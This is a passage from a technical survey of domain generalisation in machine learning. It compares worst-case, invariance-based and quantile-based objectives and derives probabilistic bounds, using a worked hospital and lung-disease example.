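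*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) compares mixtures with these wider combinations in a repeated game. In each round the learner chooses a predictor, and an opponent then chooses a combination of the known domains. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. Allowing negative weights makes the problem exponentially harder to compute, but it does not greatly increase the number of domains that the learner has to see. ERM, or a version of it with added noise, has the best possible regret in both cases. This is limited support for ERM, because regret adds up losses over rounds. A learner with low regret can still have a very high loss in one round, which the worst-case objective is meant to prevent.

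### Predicting from causes

Causal models restrict the possible domains by fixing how the label arises. In a structural equation model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and random noise, and an intervention changes one or more of these equations. Researchers usually assume that domains differ through interventions on the inputs, while the equation for the label Y stays the same. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Haavelmo was the first to formalise the result that a model predicting Y from its direct causes remains valid under interventions on the other variables.

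A small example from Eastwood and colleagues has one cause and one effect of Y, in the chain X1 → Y → X2:

X1 = N1, Y = X1 + N_Y, X2 = Y + N2.

The noise terms are independent with mean zero and variances 1, 2 and s, respectively, and only s changes by domain. X1 might be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X2 a laboratory's measurement of severity, which is noisier at some hospitals than at others. The loss is squared error, which has no upper limit. A predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

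(1 − a − b)² + 2(1 − b)² + s b².

Using X1 alone (a = 1, b = 0) gives risk 2 in every domain. Weights of one half on each input give risk 0.5 + 0.25s. This risk is 1 when s = 2, half that of using X1 alone, and stays below 2 until s reaches 6. At s = 100 it is 25.5, and it grows without limit as s increases. The risk does not depend on s only if b = 0, and a = 1 is then the best choice. If s can be arbitrarily large, X1 alone is therefore the only linear predictor that minimises worst-case risk.

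The argument extends to non-linear predictors if interventions can set the inputs directly. If an intervention fixes X1 at x1 and X2 at x2, then Y = x1 + N_Y, and any predictor f has risk 2 + (x1 − f(x1, x2))². The causal rule has risk 2 under every such intervention, and any other rule has a higher risk under at least one. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* proves the general result for interventions of any strength on every variable except Y. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) proposes thinking of causality itself as a worst-case prediction problem, with the causal coefficients as its solution.

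The result depends on interventions being unlimited. If s has a maximum, the worst domain is the one at that maximum, and its best weights are b = 2/(2 + s) and a = 1 − b.

| Largest s in the set | Weight on X2 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 2 |

For any finite limit, the min-max predictor relies partly on the laboratory measurement. It discards it completely only if the set includes laboratories whose results are almost pure noise.

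### Learning the causal rule from several domains

The causal inputs are usually not known in advance, and min-max training does not identify them. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals with s = 1 and s = 3. ERM puts a weight of 0.5 on X2, and min-max training puts 0.4. At a hospital with s = 100, the risk is 25.5 for ERM, 16.7 for min-max training and 2 for the causal rule.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead looks for a relationship that is the same in every training domain. Regressing Y on X1 gives a coefficient of 1 at both hospitals. Regressing Y on X2 gives 0.75 at one and 0.5 at the other, and regressing Y on both inputs also gives different coefficients at the two hospitals. So X1 has a stable relationship with Y and X2 does not. In general, IRM chooses a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w that acts on it:

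minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every training domain e.

The constraint rules out features whose best use differs between domains. A representation that discards everything would be perfectly stable across domains but useless for prediction, so it is excluded by minimising the loss.

Solving this exactly is difficult, because every constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty. For each domain it takes the derivative of the risk as all predictions are multiplied by a number near 1, and adds its square to the training loss. If rescaling the predictions would lower the risk in some domain, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. In the example, the derivative is zero when

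a² + 2ab + (3 + s)b² = a + 3b.

This can hold for two different values of s only if b = 0, and then a is 0 or 1. Two hospitals are therefore enough to recover the causal rule.

Another way to encourage stability is to penalise differences in risk. Krueger and colleagues minimise Σ R_e + ρ · Var(R_e), where the variance is over the training domains and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the risks at the two hospitals differ by 2b², so they are equal only if b = 0. The weight on X2 falls slowly as the penalty grows, from 0.5 with no penalty to 0.22 at ρ = 100 and 0.056 at ρ = 10,000.

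Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if the domains include three different interventions on each input. When an intervention fixes an input at some value, the risk is a quadratic function of that value, and a quadratic that is equal at three points must be constant. With 100 inputs, this would require 300 interventions.

### How invariance methods fail

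Equal risks are the wrong target when some domains are inherently harder to predict. Suppose the laboratories are equally noisy but the variance of N_Y is 2 at one hospital and 4 at another. The causal rule then has risks of 2 and 4. Equal risks require a weight of 1 on X2, so a strong penalty leads to a predictor based on the effect, X2, instead of the cause, X1. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data. IRM handles this case better because the coefficient on X1 is still 1 at both hospitals.

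IRM's weakness is instead the number of training domains it needs. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a model in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every domain, while the relationship for r environmental features changes by domain. They assumed unlimited data from each of n training domains. If the observed data are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor when n is greater than r. When n is r or less, it relies on environmental features.

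The reason is that there can be too few training domains for the number of environmental features, r. For the same classifier to be optimal for a weighted sum of these features in every training domain, the r weights must satisfy one linear equation per domain. With r or fewer domains, there is generally a solution. The weighted sum then passes the test for invariance and lowers the training loss, so IRM includes it, but the weights need not satisfy the equation for a new domain. The lung example has only one environmental feature, X2, so two hospitals were enough to rule it out. A photograph may have thousands, such as the colours and textures of the background, in which case even the 243 training cameras of iWildCam would be too few.

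With non-linear data, having more domains than environmental features no longer guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features close to the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Few training examples fall outside the region where it uses only invariant features. With 1,000 environmental features, the share can be below one in 30 trillion, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. In a domain far enough from the training domains, nearly every example falls outside the region. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label also reverses there, the error can exceed 97%. The same construction works against penalties on differences in risk. It proves that the penalties permit a bad solution, though not that training will find one. This removes the guarantee that was the reason for preferring these methods to ERM.

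IRMv1 can also fail where the original IRM would succeed. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced a coloured-digit task to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other, but 10% in the test domain. They calculated the following losses (half the squared error) from the exact distributions, so the losses contain no sampling error.

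| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, idealised practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version is worse than ERM in the test domain. Its test for invariance checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, and a predictor that uses colour can pass. In this family of domains the condition is linear in how often colour agrees with the label, so a predictor that meets it in two domains meets it in all of them. Adding training domains, even infinitely many, would not rule out such a predictor.

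All of these methods assume that an invariant rule exists. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, object that the domain may change how causes determine the label. If the same exposure causes more severe disease in one population than in another, no single coefficient on X1 is right for both. They instead fit one classifier per training domain and weight the classifiers by how closely each domain resembles the new one. This requires unlabelled data from the new domain, which is not available when the predictor must be fixed in advance.

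### Matching the worst surviving predictor

Instead of restricting the domains, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu lower the goal. They assume that the class F contains at least one predictor with error at most α on every training domain. For a slightly higher threshold β, they call the predictors in F with error at most β on every training domain the benchmark set. These predictors are the ones that the evidence has not ruled out. With sampling confidence 1 − δ, the learned predictor f̂ must satisfy

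error of f̂ on D ≤ highest error on D of any predictor in the benchmark set, plus ε,

for every distribution D over inputs and labels. No assumption connects D to the training domains.

The guarantee at the children's clinic depends on which hospitals are in the training data. If they all treat only adults, both rival predictors remain. One of them has error 1 at the clinic, so the bound there is vacuous. Adding a training hospital that treats children eliminates the wrong predictor. If every remaining predictor is accurate on children, the bound becomes informative, even though the learner's method has not changed. However, nobody can calculate the bound without knowing D, so a developer can meet the target and still not know whether the tool is safe at a particular clinic.

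Any member of the benchmark set meets the target automatically, so the learner only has to find one. Let d be the VC dimension of F. The total number of labelled examples that this takes, for the hardest class of that dimension and up to logarithmic factors, is

β/(β − α)² · n(d + ln(1/δ)).

For fixed α, β and δ, the learner needs a total of order dn examples. The lower bound comes from a class with one predictor that is good everywhere and n blocks of bad predictors. Each bad predictor looks good on every training domain except one, where its error is just above β. To eliminate all the bad predictors, the learner has to test predictors on every training domain. A total of order d + n examples would be enough to do well on the n training domains alone, so most of the examples are needed to prepare for an arbitrary new domain.

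The learner needs far fewer examples if a predictor may stay in the benchmark set despite failing on a small fraction γ of the training domains. The factor n becomes 1/γ, and for constant γ the total number of examples is of order d, however many domains there are. The learner can check a random sample of a few times 1/γ domains instead of all n, because a predictor that fails on more than a fraction γ of the domains will probably fail on at least one in the sample.

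With 1,000 hospitals, a class with d = 100, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the strict version needs about 4.1 million patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Allowing failure at 1% of hospitals reduces this to about 410,000, and allowing 5% reduces it to about 82,000. Allowing failures weakens the guarantee, because the benchmark set now includes predictors that fail at a few hospitals, and the learner only has to match the worst of them. If the new clinic resembles one of those few hospitals, the relaxed guarantee may be worthless there.

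In the hardest case, a few labelled patients from the new clinic would not reduce the number needed from the hospitals. That number starts to fall only when the clinic supplies about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² patients, roughly 10,000 for ε = 0.1, which is enough to train a predictor on the clinic's data alone.

### The charge of overcaution

Critics argue that worst-case methods give up too much accuracy to prepare for domains that will probably never occur. In the 2021 paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues call the focus on the worst case "often unnecessarily conservative", because future domains do not come from an opponent who has studied the predictor. Eastwood and colleagues make a similar complaint.

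In the lung example, guarding against the worst hospital can raise the average risk. Suppose s is 2 at 95% of hospitals and 50 at the rest. Giving each input a weight of one half yields an average risk of 1.6, compared with 2 for the causal rule. The equal weights halve the risk at 95% of hospitals, where the causal rule discards a useful laboratory measurement, but their risk at the rest is 13.

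Supporters can reply that the two possible mistakes differ in size. Using the causal rule when the equal weights would have been better raises the risk by at most 1.5, since the risk of the equal weights never falls below 0.5. The opposite mistake can raise the risk without limit. This reply is strong for squared error but weaker for error rates, where neither mistake can raise the error rate by more than 1.

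They also reply that predictors become too cautious when the set of domains is too large. Sagawa and colleagues agree that some common choices, such as every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, produce pessimistic predictors that prepare for implausible cases. They built their sets from groups that correspond to a known problem, such as birds against an unusual background, and with early stopping they lost only 1 to 3 percentage points of average accuracy. For causal methods, *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) introduces a parameter that sets how strong an intervention the predictor must withstand. As the parameter tends to infinity, the solution approaches the causal rule, provided that the training domains disturb the inputs in enough directions and do not change Y's own equation. A moderate value gives a compromise, much like capping s at 18 and keeping a weight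 of 0.1 on the laboratory measurement.

This answers the charge, but it makes the worst-case objective depend on a judgement about which domains are plausible, in this case that s will not exceed 18. If a laboratory has s = 100, the predictor designed for 18 has a risk of 2.62, which is worse than the causal rule but far better than the 25.5 of the equal-weights predictor. In this example, a moderate allowance for bad domains gives considerable protection even when the limit is wrong, because the risk grows with the square of the weight on X2, but a classifier trained without data from children has no comparable protection.

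## The case for a bound on most domains

Capping the laboratory noise at 18 means deciding by hand which hospitals are too extreme to prepare for. Eastwood and colleagues prefer to leave out the rarest hospitals. They argue that domain generalisation should be judged by how likely a predictor is to work in a new domain, rather than by its average or worst-case error. They want a guarantee that the error at a hospital drawn from Q is at most t with probability α. The developer chooses α, and training makes t as low as it can. Control engineers had replaced worst-case guarantees with probabilistic ones long before, because designing for the worst case made their designs overcautious.

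### Minimising a quantile of the risk

The α-quantile of a predictor's risk is

q_α(f) = the smallest t such that R_e(f) ≤ t with probability at least α, with e drawn from Q.

Quantile risk minimisation (QRM) chooses the predictor with the lowest q_α(f). The failure fraction κ is 1 − α. Banks apply the same quantile to portfolio losses and call it value at risk.

At α = 1 the quantile is the essential supremum, so QRM is the worst-case objective. At α = 0.5 QRM minimises the median risk. This is the average-case objective if the mean and median of the risk distribution are equal for every predictor in the class, as they are for symmetric distributions. The two hospital predictors illustrate what happens for α between 0.5 and 1.

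| Predictor | Average risk | 0.5-quantile | 0.75-quantile | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

QRM picks B at α = 0.5, because B makes no errors at exactly half of the hospitals. It picks A at α = 0.75, because B's score jumps from 0 to 0.5 as α passes 0.5 and stays there. B has the lower median and average risk here, but the two measures can rank A and B differently. If B had a risk of 0.5 at 55% of the hospitals and made no errors at the rest, its average risk would be 0.275, still below A's, but its median risk would be 0.5, above A's.

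Using this objective does not require describing Q. Hospitals can differ in many ways, but the objective depends on each one only through the predictor's risk there, and n training domains give n observations of that risk.

### Estimating the quantile

The algorithm, empirical QRM, usually starts from a network that ERM has already trained. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average loss L_j on each training domain.
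2. Put a bell curve around each L_j and average the n curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. The estimated probability that a new domain's risk is at most t is F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ Φ((t − L_j)/h), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bells.
3. Find the t at which F̂(t) = α.
4. Adjust the network's parameters with a gradient step that lowers this t.

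The default bandwidth is (4/(3n))^(1/5) times the standard deviation of the n risks.

The bells extend past the largest L_j, so the estimated quantile can exceed every training risk. Without them, the estimated probability of a risk above the largest L_j would be zero, and every α above 1 − 1/n would give plain min-max training. Suppose the training set has ten hospitals and B fails at five. The bandwidth is then 0.18, and B's estimated quantiles are 0.25 at α = 0.5, 0.50 at α = 0.75 and 0.65 at α = 0.9. For A, all ten risks are equal, so the bells have no width and the estimate is 0.3 at every level.

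B's error never exceeds 0.5. The figure of 0.65 comes from assuming that risks extend beyond the largest one seen, in proportion to their spread within the training set, and thin out like the tail of a normal distribution. For B this assumption makes the estimate too high, and above α = 0.999 it gives an error rate greater than 1. For a predictor that fails rarely but completely, the estimate can be far too low. Ten hospitals provide almost no information about the worst 1% of hospitals, so the estimate there depends on the choice of bandwidth. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different bandwidth rules amount to different assumptions about the tail.

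A simpler version fits one normal distribution to all the risks. The objective is then

mean of the training risks + Φ⁻¹(α) × their standard deviation.

At α = 0.5 the second term is zero and the objective is the mean training risk. At α = 0.975 the second term adds 1.96 standard deviations to that mean. The objective is close to the variance penalty of Krueger and colleagues, but a developer can choose α according to how often failure is tolerable, whereas their ρ has no such meaning.

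### What the estimate guarantees

Let q̂_α(f) be the estimated quantile. The convergence theorem says that, with high probability over the training data, every f in F satisfies

q_{α−ε₂}(f) ≤ q̂_α(f) + ε₁,

where ε₁ tends to zero as the number of examples per domain grows and ε₂ tends to zero as the number of domains grows. Too few patients per hospital make the error level in the promise wrong, and too few hospitals make the share of hospitals wrong. With ε₂ = 0.05, an estimate at level 0.9 covers only 85% of hospitals. (The paper's main text bounds the gap in both directions. The proof covers only this direction, which is the one a guarantee needs.)

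The proof also uses smoothing because a rich class of predictors could produce so many different risk distributions on n domains that some would look good by luck. Smooth curves vary less, so a finite collection of them approximates all the rest, and the proof applies a standard inequality for estimated distributions to each member of the collection. Smoothing introduces a bias, since the smoothed curve differs from the true one. If the risk distribution has a bounded density, ε₂ shrinks roughly as (log n/n)^(1/3), which is slower than the 1/√n of the average-case bound. Ignoring constants, this is 0.28 for the 243 training cameras of iWildCam, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 9,000 domains. This result does not apply to B, because B's risk takes only two values.

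The theorem shows that the method targets the right quantity, but at realistic sizes it does not guarantee that α = 0.9 corresponds to 90% of domains.

### Recovering the causal rule

As α approaches 1, the term Φ⁻¹(α) grows without limit and differences in risk between training domains become intolerable. Suppose the class contains a predictor with the same risk r₀ on every training domain. The trained predictor cannot score worse than that one, so

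mean + Φ⁻¹(α) × standard deviation ≤ r₀.

If the loss is never negative, the standard deviation is at most r₀/Φ⁻¹(α), which tends to zero as α approaches 1. In the limit, the predictor has equal risks on all training domains, no higher than r₀. The kernel version behaves the same way, provided its bandwidth can vanish only when the risks are equal. The default bandwidth rule has this property. Silverman's rule is a popular alternative that worked better on small samples, but it lacks this property because it can use the interquartile range of the risks, which can be zero even when a few domains differ.

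Equal risks identify the causal rule under these conditions:

- The label is a linear function of its causes plus noise, all the causes are among the inputs, and the predictors are linear with squared error.
- The causal rule has the same risk in every domain.
- No other linear rule has a risk that is equal across the training domains and at most that of the causal rule.

The last condition, that the domains differ in the right way, is met if, for example, each input that is an effect of Y has its mean shifted in at least one domain and the remaining inputs are not perfectly correlated. This is weaker than requiring three interventions per input, as the theorem of Krueger and colleagues does. Variation in the causes alone is not enough. If the lung hospitals differ only in how widely exposure to the pollutant varies, each rule with a + b = 1 has the same risk at every hospital, and the best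 of these rules uses both inputs. With s = 2, equal weights again have half the risk of the causal rule. Eastwood and colleagues say in an appendix that the causal rule has the lowest risk in this case if the laboratory noise is larger than the noise in Y. This contradicts the formula for the risk, because a blend of the two inputs always has lower risk than either one alone.

Convergence to the limit is also slow. One example uses the two lung hospitals with s = 1 and s = 3 and the simpler version of the objective.

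| Level α | Weight on the laboratory measurement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 0.9999 | 0.22 |
| 1 − e^(−1000) | 0.03 |

Min-max training gives a weight of 0.4, so training with α = 0.9 already prepares the model for hospitals noisier than any in the data. But getting close to the causal rule takes values of α like the last one, which Eastwood and colleagues used in an experiment with coloured digits. At such values, nobody could check α as a probability, and it is in effect a penalty weight like ρ.

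The second condition fails if Y is noisier at some hospitals, and requiring equal risks then favours a rule based on the effect of Y, as with risk extrapolation. Eastwood and colleagues reply that this may be what a user wants. As the noise in Y grows, the causal rule's risk grows without limit, while a rule that reports the laboratory measurement has risk s everywhere. A user who wants to know what causes the disease should look for an invariant relationship, but equal risks may be better for one who needs a stable error.

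### How many domains min-max training needs

Eastwood and colleagues fix the share of domains and minimise the error level. Dwork, Hu and Shao fix the level τ, say 0.3, and ask how many training domains it takes to make failures rare:

Pr[R_e(f) > τ] ≤ κ, with e drawn from Q.

They assume that the class contains some predictor with error at most τ − Δ on essentially every domain, where the margin Δ > 0, and they assume nothing about how the domains are related. They use min-max training, which does not require τ or Δ as inputs.

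The number of domains needed depends on how many patterns of success and failure the class can produce. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some predictor has error below τ − Δ on every domain in the first part and above τ on every domain in the second. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. It is the VC dimension with domains in place of points and success or failure in place of the two labels.

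The class that contains only A and B has d = 1 when τ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.05. At a hospital where B fails, A passes with an error of 0.3 and B fails with an error of 0.5, so the class shatters that hospital. It cannot shatter two hospitals, because that requires four patterns and hence four predictors. A larger class could shatter a pair of hospitals, one for adults and one for children, if it had one predictor that is accurate at both, one that is accurate only at the adult hospital, one that is accurate only at the children's hospital, and one that is accurate at neither. If every predictor that fails at the adult hospital also fails at the children's hospital, no predictor is accurate only at the children's hospital, and d for this pair drops to 1.

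With sampling confidence 1 − δ, min-max training achieves a failure fraction of order

(d log² n + log(1/δ))/n.

This requires enough examples per domain to estimate every predictor's error there to within a small ε, and the good predictor then needs an error of at most τ − Δ − 2ε. The proof runs as follows:

1. The good predictor has low error on every training domain, and min-max training finds one whose highest estimated error is no greater. Allowing for ε, its true error is below τ − Δ on all n domains.
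2. Consider a single bad predictor, one that exceeds τ on more than a fraction κ of domains. The chance that it passes on all n training domains is at most (1 − κ)^n, which is below e^(−κn). For K bad predictors the total chance is at most K e^(−κn), and this equals δ when κ = (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n.
3. F may be infinite, so the proof has to count patterns instead of predictors. For each predictor, label a domain 1 if the error there is above τ, 0 if it is below τ − Δ, and "unknown" if it is in between. Such a labelling with gaps is called a partial concept. By the definition of d, the class of these labellings has VC dimension d.
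4. Draw a second set of n domains, as in the symmetrisation argument for the average risk. A bad predictor probably fails on many of them, so it can look good only if all its failures happen to land in the second set. This event depends only on the pattern of labels on 2n domains.
5. An existing lemma on partial concepts shows that one can fill in the unknowns using at most n^(O(d log n)) complete patterns. The logarithm of this number takes the place of ln K and has order d log² n.

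The margin matters in the third step because a predictor whose error is near τ could pass or fail depending on tiny differences between domains. Labelling these cases "unknown" keeps them out of the count.

The failure fraction falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the average-case bound, because the learner looks for a predictor with no failures in training, and estimating a failure rate near zero takes fewer domains than estimating a moderate one. This faster rate requires the assumption that one predictor is good on every domain. If labels at a few hospitals are so noisy that no predictor does well there, the assumption fails and min-max training focuses on those hospitals, whereas QRM can ignore them.

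Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, up to a maximum of order 1. In its hard case, most draws from Q give an easy domain on which every predictor is perfect. The remaining probability, 4κ, is spread over d informative domains. Each has two possible versions, and no predictor can handle both. A learner that has not seen an informative domain can only guess its version. With n draws it sees about 4κn of these domains, so to see half of them it needs n to be at least of order d/κ. The lower bound does not match the upper bound exactly, because it applies to a slightly stricter error threshold than τ and its construction may add a few domains to the original family.

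The factor log² n is large in practice. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, a failure fraction of 0.1 requires about 8,000 domains by the upper bound and only 130 by the lower bound. For the 243 cameras, the upper bound on the failure fraction is vacuous at d = 10 and 0.14 at d = 1. Nobody has a general way to compute d, and Dwork and colleagues list this as an open problem. The later result of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, which tolerates failure at a few sources, reduces the number of examples but leaves this question open.

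### The link to VC dimension

If v is the VC dimension of the class, d is at most of order v log(1/Δ). If a class shatters k domains, it contains 2^k predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than Δ on some domain. A sample of order k/Δ² from each domain is enough to tell them all apart, so they must label these examples in 2^k different ways. A class of VC dimension v can label N points in only about N^v ways, which limits k. Any class that is learnable from one domain is therefore learnable in this sense, at any fixed margin.

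The dimension d can be much smaller than v. If no predictor's error differs by more than Δ between any two domains, d is at most 1, however complex the class. But d can also be larger than v. Rules of the form "ill if the reading exceeds c" have VC dimension 1, yet with τ = 0.3 they can shatter at least four domains at a margin of 0.01 and at least seven at 0.001. As the margin shrinks to zero, d can grow without limit.

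Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, met the same difficulty when they worked without a margin. They too minimise the share of domains on which a predictor misses a threshold, but their predictors return a set of possible labels. For each label, they measure how often the set omits it when it is the true one, and the loss is the highest of these rates. With two or more input features, linear set predictors can shatter any number of domains, so success on the training domains does not guarantee success on new ones. To restore a guarantee, they assume that the inputs for each label follow normal distributions whose covariance matrices differ between domains only in scale. Dwork and colleagues need no such assumption, but they accept a grey zone between τ − Δ and τ. Returning sets also addresses a weakness of any bound on single predictions.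 If hospitals disagree about what a symptom means, the best single diagnosis may be wrong at many of them, while a list of two can be right at nearly all. Because a list of every disease would always be right, the designer also has to keep the lists short.

### Averaging over the worst domains

Two predictors can have the same error quantile but very different errors in their worst domains. Suppose predictors C and D both have error 0.1 at 95% of hospitals, and at the remaining 5% C has error 0.2 and D has error 1. Both then have a 0.9-quantile of 0.1.

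The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), tells them apart. It is the mean domain risk over the worst fraction 1 − α of domains. The worst 10% of hospitals are half ordinary and half bad, so the tail average at α = 0.9 is 0.15 for C and 0.55 for D. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling (2026)* uses the same score at this level to measure expected risk on the hardest 10% of tasks. A formula that also works when many domains have the same risk is

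CVaR_α(f) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(R_e(f) − t, 0)]/(1 − α).

The minimum occurs at the α-quantile, so the tail average is the quantile plus a term for how far the risks beyond the quantile exceed it. The tail average is therefore never lower than the quantile.

At α = 0 the tail average is the ordinary average risk, whatever the median is, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the essential supremum. The tail average is also a worst case. It is the highest average risk that an opponent can reach by changing the probabilities of the domains without multiplying any of them by more than 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the opponent can move all the probability to the hospitals where B fails, so B's tail average is 0.5, which is higher than A's, although B has the lower median. A has the lower tail average at every α above one sixth.

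The two scores also differ in how hard they are to estimate. Eastwood and colleagues note that convergence is easier to prove for the tail average than for a quantile, because only the tail average can be written with expectations. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk (2026)* cautions that the tail's threshold is estimated from the same data, so errors in it carry over to the tail average. The tail also contains little data. For example, the worst 10% of iWildCam's 48 test cameras is about five cameras.

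### What a quantile leaves out

QRM's indifference between C and D is a serious objection to using it as a safety objective. A learner that minimises the exact 0.9-quantile would turn C into D to reduce error elsewhere by even the smallest amount. Dwork and colleagues' target has the same gap, since it puts no limit on the error at the hospitals where it permits failure. Min-max training at least never sacrifices one training hospital to reduce error at the others.

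Supporters can answer by raising α or by switching to the tail average. The smoothed estimate is also somewhat sensitive to risks above the quantile, because its bandwidth depends on all the risks. If nine of ten training hospitals have error 0.1 and the error at the tenth rises from 0.2 to 1, the exact 0.75-quantile stays at 0.1, but the smoothed one rises from 0.12 to 0.28. This protection is a side effect of having few domains. The bandwidth shrinks as domains are added, so the estimate of the quantile becomes more accurate but less sensitive to the risks above it.

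The shortage of domains is harder to answer. Suppose a developer tests a finished predictor on k held-out domains, with enough examples to know its error on each. If more than a fraction κ of all domains had a higher error than the worst of the k, the chance that the test included none of those higher-error domains would be at most (1 − κ)^k. Therefore, with 95% confidence, the share of domains with an error above the highest seen is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

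| Held-out domains | Share of domains that may be worse than the worst one seen |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The DomainBed datasets have far too few domains to support a claim about a 0.9-quantile, and Eastwood and colleagues say that quantiles cannot be meaningfully compared on them. They argue that α still controls how cautious the predictor is when domains are few, even if it no longer measures a probability. They also report that, on the datasets with many domains, training at a higher α tended to lower the upper quantiles of test risk.

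Their other reply is to collect better data by picking 100 US hospitals at random, training on them at the desired α, and installing the system everywhere, expecting it to succeed with probability of about α. The theorem does not support that expectation with 100 hospitals, because ε₂ is about 0.36 before constants. It is safer to train on 41 of the hospitals and test on the other 59. The highest error among the 59 then bounds the error at 95% of hospitals with 95% confidence, whatever the training method and however poor the estimate of α. Both plans depend on choosing the hospitals at random. Eastwood and colleagues concede that independence is rare in practice, because hospitals share funders and suppliers. A hospital that opens after the draw is also outside the population that the bound describes.

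## Turning an average-case bound into a bound on nearly every domain

Most theory of domain generalisation bounds the average risk, but a hospital that installs a predictor is affected by the error at that hospital. A predictor with a low average error cannot have a high error at many hospitals, and how many depends on how widely its errors vary. Let μ be the average risk, which is the mean of the risk distribution, and let σ be the distribution's standard deviation. From μ alone, or from μ and σ together, we can calculate a level that the risk stays under on all but a fraction κ of domains.

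### What the average alone implies

Risks cannot be negative, so no domain can cancel out a bad one. If a share s of domains has risk t or more, those domains add at least s·t to the average, and therefore s ≤ μ/t. This is Markov's inequality. With t = μ/κ it becomes

R_e(f) < μ/κ, on all but at most a fraction κ of domains.

An average error of 0.05 therefore means that at most 10% of hospitals have an error of 0.5 or more, and at most 5% have an error of 1. The bound is vacuous when κ is 0.05 or less.

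Nobody can improve on Markov's bound using the average alone. Dwork and colleagues describe a predictor with error 1 on a quarter of domains and no errors on the rest. Its average error is 0.25, and Markov's bound at κ = 0.25 is exactly 1. The same construction works at any level t between μ and 1. A predictor with risk t on a share μ/t of domains, and zero elsewhere, has average μ and reaches Markov's limit. If t is slightly below μ/κ, slightly more than a fraction κ of domains have risk t. So any formula that uses only μ and κ and holds for every predictor must give at least μ/κ or be vacuous.

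### Adding the spread

A predictor that reaches Markov's limit has very uneven errors, so we can rule it out if we know that the errors are fairly even. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows the usual method, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared distance between a domain's risk and the mean μ to get Chebyshev's inequality. If the risk has variance σ² across domains, at most a share σ²/s² of domains have a risk that differs from μ by s or more.

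Chebyshev's inequality also counts domains where the risk is unusually low, which do no harm. Cantelli's inequality counts only the high side, and its proof shifts the risk by some amount u ≥ 0 before squaring:

1. If R_e(f) ≥ μ + s, then (R_e(f) − μ + u)² ≥ (s + u)².
2. The left-hand side has expected value σ² + u². By Markov's inequality, the share of domains with R_e(f) ≥ μ + s is at most (σ² + u²)/(s + u)².
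3. This is smallest at u = σ²/s, where it equals σ²/(σ² + s²).
4. Setting it equal to κ and solving for s gives s = σ√((1−κ)/κ).

The conversion is therefore

R_e(f) ≤ μ + σ√((1−κ)/κ), on all but at most a fraction κ of domains.

The coefficient of σ is 3 at κ = 0.1, 4.4 at κ = 0.05 and 9.9 at κ = 0.01. Chebyshev's inequality gives 3.2, 4.5 and 10, so ignoring deviations below the mean improves the bound only a little when κ is small.

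Hospital predictor A has error 0.3 at every hospital, so σ is zero and the bound is 0.3 at any κ. Predictor B has error 0 at half of the hospitals and 0.5 at the other half, so μ = σ = 0.25. At κ = 0.5, Cantelli's bound for B is 0.5, which equals its error at the worse half of the hospitals. At κ = 0.1 the bound is 1, which is vacuous, even though B's error never exceeds 0.5. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every risk distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, including some with a longer tail than B's.

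Cantelli's bound is lower than Markov's whenever σ is less than μ√((1−κ)/κ). At κ = 0.1, this holds when the standard deviation is less than three times the mean.

### The 2022 theorem

To use Cantelli's inequality, a developer has to know σ. Li and colleagues wanted a bound for safety-critical systems that did not require this, and they point out that a small variance on the training domains need not mean a small variance over all domains. They used the average itself to limit the variance. Their theorem starts from any number A that bounds the average risk with confidence 1−2δ, such as the one from their Rademacher bound. With confidence at least 1−(2δ+κ) over the training data and the next domain, it states that

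R_e(f) ≤ A + √(((1−κ)/κ) · A).

The proof has three steps:

1. The risk lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the risk itself. Hence σ² = E[R_e(f)²] − μ² ≤ E[R_e(f)²] ≤ E[R_e(f)] = μ.
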